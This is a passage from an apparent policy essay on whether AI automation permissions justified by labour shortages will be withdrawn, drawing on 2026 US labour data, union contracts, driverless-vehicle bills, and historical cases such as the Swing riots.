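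AI may fill a gap that nothing else is ready to fill. Suppose a rural area needs 1,000 hours of doctors' time a week and has 900. AI then does 150 hours of this work by renewing prescriptions, so the doctors need to supply only 850. The shortage seems to be over, but if the state withdraws the AI for that reason, the area is 100 hours short again. If doctors who supplied a total of 40 hours a week have since retired and not been replaced, it is 140 hours short.

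This favours long-lasting permissions, but it is an inference, because the AI permissions are too new to show whether regulators will reason this way. It also assumes that the AI saves doctors' time, and Utah had no robust evidence of that in the spring of 2026. The saving may be small as long as doctors still check every renewal.

Driverless taxis in a city with plenty of drivers are easier to withdraw than AI in a town without a psychiatrist. Training a doctor takes about a decade, so a rural clinic that lost its AI could not quickly hire a replacement. But when California suspended Cruise, passengers in San Francisco could take a Waymo or a car with a driver. Driverless taxis could become harder to withdraw if a city relied on them for so long that most of its drivers found other work.

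Regulators can withdraw part of a permission even when people depend on it. When Utah found problems with two medicines on Doctronic's list, it removed them and let the rest of the trial continue. Regulators who fear bringing back a shortage will probably narrow a permission before they end it.

### Do large economic gains prevent restriction?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that the gains from advanced AI would make it unusually hard to restrict. They say AI that can do most human work could raise economic output many times over, and that governments would want this wealth and the military power that came with it. Countries would also fear falling behind if they held back.

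Erdil and Besiroglu's historical example is England, which tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. But people smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that there are few close historical comparisons, because hardly any technology has raised output tenfold. They conclude that regulation is unlikely to prevent very fast growth, though it may delay it.

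The English case is a poor guide to restrictions on use. England tried to stop other countries from adopting its machines, but had no power over those countries once the machines crossed the border. British engineering unions, by contrast, controlled who could run certain machines in many workshops until 1915.

Restricting AI in one sector is also easier than restricting it everywhere. Governments would have to monitor computing worldwide to stop all development of advanced AI, and this would get harder as training became cheaper. A state can stop AI from prescribing just by threatening the licences of pharmacies that fill the prescriptions. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves list bans on unsupervised AI in courtrooms or hospitals as a possible form of regulation. Such a ban works best where people must go through a licensed institution, so Illinois can control clinics more easily than private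 chatbot conversations.

However, a ban in one sector may become more expensive as AI spreads through the others. Erdil and Besiroglu use a simple model in which the economy needs many different tasks and AI does some of them almost without limit. If f is the share of tasks that only people can do, automation multiplies output by

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where ρ (rho) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. With ρ at −1, which they consider plausible, output rises by a factor of 1/f². If people must still do 10% of tasks, output rises 100-fold. If sector bans raise that share to 20%, it rises only 25-fold, so the bans cost three quarters of the possible output.

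These numbers are illustrative. The model treats every task as equally important and AI as almost infinitely productive, whereas a ban on AI therapy would not stop factories from making steel. But the direction of the result is plausible. A rule that keeps human workers in a hospital costs little when people also do most other work, and much more when hospitals are one of the few places still short of labour. If so, pressure to lift the restriction would grow over time, even if the danger that justified it stayed the same.

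### The limits of historical comparison

Researchers have debated the value of analogies for AI most thoroughly in the case of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies develop much of it, experts disagree about its risks, and it changes quickly in ways that are hard to predict.

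Hatz accepts many of these differences but thinks the comparison can still be useful. It can give researchers concepts for describing a problem, or examples of failed policies to avoid. It can also make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, as when scholars revive the 1940s plans for international control of atomic energy. These uses don't require AI to closely resemble a bomb, and it is also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

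The same objections apply to comparing AI with hoes, insecticides and mining nozzles. A short-handled hoe was the same tool in 1975 as in 1935, so evidence about back injuries stayed relevant. But an AI product can change with every update, so a regulator who renews its permission may be judging a different tool from the one in the trial. Utah's slides for the medical board include checks for such changes as a possible part of a permanent system.

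A hoe also has only a few uses, whereas a general AI model can both write a sick note and discuss someone's depression. A sector-specific rule therefore has to define an activity, such as therapy, and companies can stay outside the definition by changing how they describe their product. Sellers of compounded weight-loss drugs did something similar when they switched to "personalized" versions.

The older cases aren't enough to estimate reliably how likely Utah is to withdraw a permission, but they suggest that it matters whether the law defines when the need has ended. The right to copy semaglutide ended on time partly because Congress had defined a shortage in terms the FDA could check. Utah has not said how many clinicians would be enough, so no official has to notice when the shortage ends.

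## Will labour politics restrict AI where workers are not scarce?

Workers who compete with AI will probably notice when a labour shortage ends, even if no official has to. While jobs are plentiful, a driver or copywriter who loses work to AI can find something similar, and employers can truthfully say they had nobody else to hire. This suggests that people will offer little resistance to automation where workers are scarce but more where work is hard to find, so a permission justified by a shortage will come under attack when hiring weakens.

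Suppose a worker earns $60,000 a year. If she loses her job to a machine and finds an equally good one after a month, it costs her $5,000. If the search takes six months and the new job pays 10% less for five years, it costs her $60,000. She has far more reason to strike or call her legislator if she expects the second outcome.

Weak hiring could make workers want restrictions on AI more but win them less often. Employers fear a strike less when unemployed people would take the strikers' jobs, as British engineers found in 1922.

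### The American labour market in late 2026

Whether American workers are scarce depends on the measure. Unemployment fell to a low 4.0% in November 2026, but employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that the rate fell because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. One economist he quotes thinks the country is at or near full employment and has few people left to hire, while another describes a "low hire, low fire" economy.

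Hiring probably matters more than unemployment for this prediction. A worker who still has a job but could not find another has good reason to fear being replaced by a machine. Conditions also differ by industry. In November, health care added 17,000 jobs, while transport and warehousing lost 13,000.

Office workers have the clearest reason to worry. A November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off.

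AI's share of that gap is uncertain. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree as other possible causes. The gap would also shrink by more than a third if the assumed trend in white-collar employment growth after 2019 were a quarter of a percentage point lower each year. Job advertisements are better evidence of an effect from AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while in the broader economy it hardly changed.

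Counts of layoffs give a much smaller number. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. But it could be too high, because a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Another firm's monthly count fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, a drop that would be odd if companies were steadily replacing people.

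Goldman's model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month from AI as of June. In August, its researchers described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

The timing of future layoffs may matter more for politics than the total so far. Goldman thinks AI could displace one worker in 11, and finds that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do so again, many people will lose work to AI when other jobs are hardest to find. The relative calm of 2026 is therefore weak evidence about how voters would react in a recession.

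### The dockworkers' contract

The strongest recent limits on automation in the United States come from a strike. On 1 October 2024 dockworkers closed container terminals at 36 ports from Maine to Texas, and they stayed out for three days. They went back with a deal on wages, and their union settled the question of automation the following January. Rojas (2026), in *Dockworkers walked off 36 ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts*, sets out the terms, which members approved with close to 99% in favour:

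- Employers may not install equipment that works with no human involvement at all.
- They may install semi-automated cranes, but must add a job alongside each one.
- Both sides must agree to any new technology, and an arbitrator decides if they can't.
- The contract raises wages by 62% over six years and expires on 30 September 2030.

The second term makes cranes more expensive without banning them. If a semi-automated crane does the work of three people, the employer saves the wages of two workers instead of three, and may still find the crane worth buying. By 2030 a crane that needs one person today may need none, and the union will have to bargain again.

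The prediction does not explain this result well. American unemployment was about 4.1% when the dockworkers struck, so a shortage of jobs does not explain their win. They won because ships and cargo pile up within days when a port closes. Politicians also took their side. In December 2024 Donald Trump, then president-elect, wrote that the money saved by automating ports was nowhere near the harm it did to workers. Olson's theory of small, organised groups fits the result better.

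On the West Coast, dockworkers belong to a different union, which instead accepted labour-saving methods in 1960 in return for money. Employers agreed to pay about $5 million a year into a fund that let older men retire early and protected the others from layoffs. The new methods soon included the shipping container. British craft unions had made similar bargains in 1919, when they could waive their right to have the pre-war rules restored.

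### Requiring a human in the vehicle

Drivers' unions have asked legislators to require a person to ride in automated vehicles. In trucking, this would remove most of the financial case for automation, because drivers' pay and benefits make up roughly two fifths of the cost of running a truck.

| Place | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2023 and 2024 | A trained person in every driverless truck over 10,000 pounds | The legislature passed two bills, and the governor vetoed both |
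| Kentucky, 2024 | A licensed driver in driverless trucks over 62,000 pounds | Became law, with an end date of 31 July 2026 |
| New York, 2026 | Driverless taxis without a person on board, outside New York City | The governor proposed this in January and withdrew it in February |
| Washington, DC, 2026 | Driverless taxis, with limits on fleets and new rights for drivers | A councillor published a revised bill in November |

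Kentucky put a sunset clause on its requirement for a human driver instead of on its permission for autonomous vehicles. Supporters of the requirement therefore had to win a second vote to keep it.

The Teamsters, a union with many truck drivers, sued California on 5 August 2026 over Department of Motor Vehicles rules that let companies apply to test and deploy driverless heavy trucks. The union believes about 400,000 jobs are at stake, according to Bonk's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (2026), or 200,000, according to the headline of Carscoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026). California has roughly 200,000 heavy-truck drivers, so even the lower figure would be right only if machines replaced nearly all of them or other workers lost their jobs too.

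The state went ahead despite the suit. Lockridge (2026) reported later that month, in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, that Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies with approval to test. DiFeliciantonio (2026) points out in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* that the dispute now passes to a new governor, who will have to choose between labour and a priority of the technology industry.

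A company can put a person in the cab even when no law requires it. Aurora began driverless truck deliveries in Texas in May 2025, and within weeks the truck's manufacturer asked it to put an observer back in the driver's seat. Aurora agreed, although it said the truck did not need one.

The bill in Washington, DC would instead give workers something in exchange for the new technology, much as British unions received a promise in exchange for their consent in 1915. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a ten-hour hearing in July with testimony from more than 80 people and organisations. The revised version would let people who drive for companies like Uber organise and bargain collectively, a right that federal labour law generally does not give independent contractors. It would also cap each company at 200 vehicles and let a city agency decide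 how many one remote operator may supervise. The right to bargain is worth less to a driver if driverless taxis take most of the passengers, which may be why the bill includes the cap.

### Writers and performers

The Hollywood strikes of 2023 fit the prediction better. Studios had begun to order fewer series after years of rapid growth in streaming, so writers were already short of work when they struck in May. Their guild's contract that September allowed studios to use AI but protected writers' credit and pay. A studio could not treat AI output as written material or require a writer to use AI, and it had to tell writers if any material it gave them was produced by AI. Writers could use AI if the studio agreed.

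Film and television actors struck in July 2023 and settled in November. Under the settlement, studios needed an actor's consent to make a digital replica (a computer-generated copy of a performer's face or voice) and had to pay for it. Video game performers struck for similar protection in July 2024 and went back to work almost a year later. In July 2025 about 95% of those voting approved a contract that also lets performers withdraw consent for new uses of their replicas during a strike.

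The contracts did not guarantee anyone a job. The writers' guild reported that the number of television writing jobs fell by 42% in the 2023–24 season, partly because of the strikes but also because studios kept cutting the number of shows. The contracts also cover only the companies that signed them, so they don't apply to someone who makes a film with AI at home. The 2023 terms lasted less than three years, until May 2026 for writers and June for actors. The guilds then had to bargain over AI again with studios that knew the tools much better.

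### Japan, India and China

Japan, where workers are scarce, is the best case for the prediction. Its unemployment rate is around 2.5%, and in April 2024 the government capped truck drivers' overtime at 960 hours a year. Officials expected that, without changes, the country would be unable to move about a third of its freight by 2030. The government has set targets for driverless services instead of treating them as a threat to jobs. When Waymo came to Tokyo to test its cars, the city's largest taxi company partnered with it.

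Yet the same taxi industry fought for years to keep out ride-hailing, in which ordinary people drive passengers in their own cars. In April 2024 the government gave these drivers a necessity-based permission: they could work only in areas and at times of day when taxis were short, and under the management of taxi companies. The companies had less to fear from robots they could operate themselves than from private drivers, which suggests that they cared about controlling the new service as well as relieving the shortage.

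In December 2023 India's transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said he would never allow driverless cars because so many drivers would lose their jobs. This seems to fit a country with a large young population and too few good jobs, though Gadkari has also said repeatedly that India is short of about 2.2 million trained drivers. A country can lack both jobs and trained drivers if people want driving work but don't yet have the training. Gadkari could have cited the driver shortage as a reason to allow the cars, as Japanese officials did, but he chose to cite job losses.

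Chinese authorities have protected some workers from AI without restricting the technology. In the summer of 2024, with youth unemployment at about 17%, taxi drivers in Wuhan complained that Baidu's several hundred driverless taxis were taking their fares, but the cars kept running. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man who had collected map data by hand until his employer automated the work and dismissed him. Arbitrators found the dismissal unlawful, reasoning that the company had chosen to adopt AI, so this was not the sort of unforeseeable change that lets an employer end a contract. The company had to compensate him but could keep using AI.

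Comparing these three countries can't isolate the effect of scarcity, because they differ in many other ways. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared many more countries and found that ageing alone accounts for about a third of the differences in how many industrial robots they adopt. This supports the idea that scarcity encourages automation, but it is weak evidence about resistance, since a factory that can't find workers will buy robots whether or not anyone would have objected.

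### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The best historical test concerns threshing machines, which separate grain from straw. English farmers bought many during the Napoleonic Wars, when the army had taken their labourers. After 1815 the soldiers came home, but farmers kept the machines, which did the threshing that had been labourers' main source of winter work. In 1830 labourers across southern and eastern England smashed the machines and burned hayricks in the Captain Swing riots.

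Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth studied nearly 3,000 incidents in *Rage against the Machines* (2020). They used old newspaper advertisements for farm sales to find out which parishes had threshing machines, and found more riots where there were more machines. Farmers might have bought machines in places that were already tense, so the economists also compared parishes by soil type, which was unrelated to tensions in 1830. The machines worked best on wheat, which grows well in heavy soils. Parishes with heavy soils had more machines and more riots, which suggests that the machines were a cause.

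As the prediction implies, the machines led to less rioting where labourers could find other work. They led to more where the enclosure of common land had already made labourers poor.

The rioters did not win a law against threshing machines, and breaking one remained a crime. The courts hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. But many farmers in the south stopped using the machines, some for years. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé considered the riots more effective than any other machine-breaking movement of the century. Fear can therefore restrict a technology without a law, and a researcher who looked only at statutes would miss the restriction.

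### What people say about automation

Survey experiments give the prediction less support. In three experiments for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang told American workers about the effects of automation on jobs. They became convinced that automation threatened jobs but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. Zhang did not vary how easily people could find other work, so her experiments test the effect of fear more than the effect of labour scarcity. In a Spanish survey by Aina Gallego and colleagues, people who worried about technology were no more likely than others to favour redistribution, but they were more likely to support policies that slow technological change.

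Large majorities of Americans have supported some limits on automation even when unemployment was low. In May 2017, when the unemployment rate was about 4.4%, the Pew Research Center surveyed 4,135 American adults. Of these, 85% favoured limiting machines to dangerous or unhealthy jobs, and 87% wanted every driverless vehicle to have a person in the driver's seat who could take over. A smaller majority, 58%, wanted to limit how many jobs businesses can automate, even if the machines are better and cheaper. The questions didn't mention any sacrifice, so the answers probably overstate how much people would give up for a limit.

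People are more willing to hand over tasks than whole jobs. In 2025 researchers at Stanford University surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations on 844 tasks they did themselves. The workers wanted AI to take over 46% of the tasks, even after considering the risk to their jobs, and the most common reason was to free time for more valuable work.

In *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley surveyed 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. Respondents supported automating 30% of the occupations with AI as it was then, and 58% if AI did the work better and more cheaply than people. They considered 12% of the occupations, including care work, therapy and religious leadership, morally wrong to automate under any conditions.

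These results don't fit the prediction well, because many places are short of therapists and carers. Much of the opposition to AI in those fields comes from a belief that a person should do the work, and a shortage doesn't remove that belief. That belief may help explain why Illinois could ban AI therapy while patients were waiting for appointments.

### The case for limits

The most practical argument for restricting AI is that workers need time to adjust. Goldman finds that workers aged 35 and older suffer most from AI layoffs, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). The consultancy McKinsey estimates that about 11 million Americans may have to move out of declining occupations over the next decade, and that only one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining (Ramírez,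 Ellingrud et al., 2026, *Workforce in motion*). Roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a certificate or other credential.

Limiting the pace of automation can spread the change over enough years for people to retire. Suppose an industry has 100,000 drivers, of whom 6,000 retire or leave each year. If machines replace 20,000 drivers a year, 14,000 must look for other work in the first year. If a rule limits the pace to 6,000 a year, none have to, but the industry takes about 17 years to automate instead of five.

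Other contract terms can give workers time to adjust at a lower cost. In 2023, hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas won advance notice of new technology and $2,000 for each year of service if it eliminates their jobs.

Limits on AI can also give bargaining power to workers who would otherwise have to accept whatever their employer offers. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, would rather do this by keeping the labour market tight. He wants to use revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services, because workers with several offers can demand better pay and conditions. If that succeeded, workers would have less need for limits on AI.

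Unions also argue that a trained person makes a vehicle safer. This is reasonable while the technology has little record on the road, and a person can also deal with a burst tyre or a police officer. The argument gets weaker as the machine improves, because someone who has watched a truck drive itself for six hours may not react quickly enough to prevent a crash.

### The case against limits

Limits on automation raise prices for customers, although the size of the increase on the docks is disputed. A 2021 study by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, found that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. If so, the limits on machines in the dockworkers' contract may cost shippers less than its 62% wage rise. A rule that keeps a person in the cab of a truck would probably cost more than the limits at ports, because the driver is a large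 part of the cost of trucking.

Delay could also lead to more deaths, since crashes involving large trucks kill more than 5,000 Americans a year. If driverless trucks would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 500 people killed. Nobody has enough data to know whether they would. The argument is much stronger for driverless taxis because of Waymo's safety record. The R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) calls the California suit obstructionist and objects that the Teamsters used to adapt to new forms of transport. They did, but most men who drove horses could learn to drive a truck, whereas driverless trucks give today's drivers no similar skill to learn.

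The third objection is that limits protect only people who already have jobs. A rule against dismissing workers doesn't help graduates whom companies decide not to hire, and most of the missing white-collar workers seem to be people who were never hired. The rule may even hurt them, because an employer who can't later replace a worker with AI has a reason not to hire one. The unions' bargain similarly left out the women who lost engineering work after 1918.

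### Resistance where workers are scarce

American railways show how long a restriction can last after the labour market has changed. Diesel locomotives have no coal fire, so they don't need a fireman to feed one. But in 1937, with unemployment around 14%, the railways agreed to keep a fireman on most diesels, which fits the prediction. Scarce jobs helped to create the rule, but it survived the labour shortage of the Second World War and the boom that followed. In 1963 an arbitration board let the railways phase out about 90% of the firemen's jobs on freight trains and in yards.

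Nurses have resisted AI during what their employers call a shortage. Hundreds rallied in San Francisco in April 2024 against its use in hospitals, and in 2025 Oregon barred AI systems from using the title "nurse". The largest nurses' union denies there is a shortage, saying that there are enough nurses but too few will accept the working conditions hospitals offer. On this view, a hospital that cites a shortage to justify AI is using it to avoid improving those conditions, so the union has a reason to object even when every nurse can find work.

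Scarcity also gives nurses the bargaining power to back up their objections, because a hospital can't easily replace them during a strike. Junior copywriters and customer service workers have more to lose from AI, but few of them belong to a union and employers can easily do without them. If they get protection, it will more likely come from voters and legislators than from a union contract.
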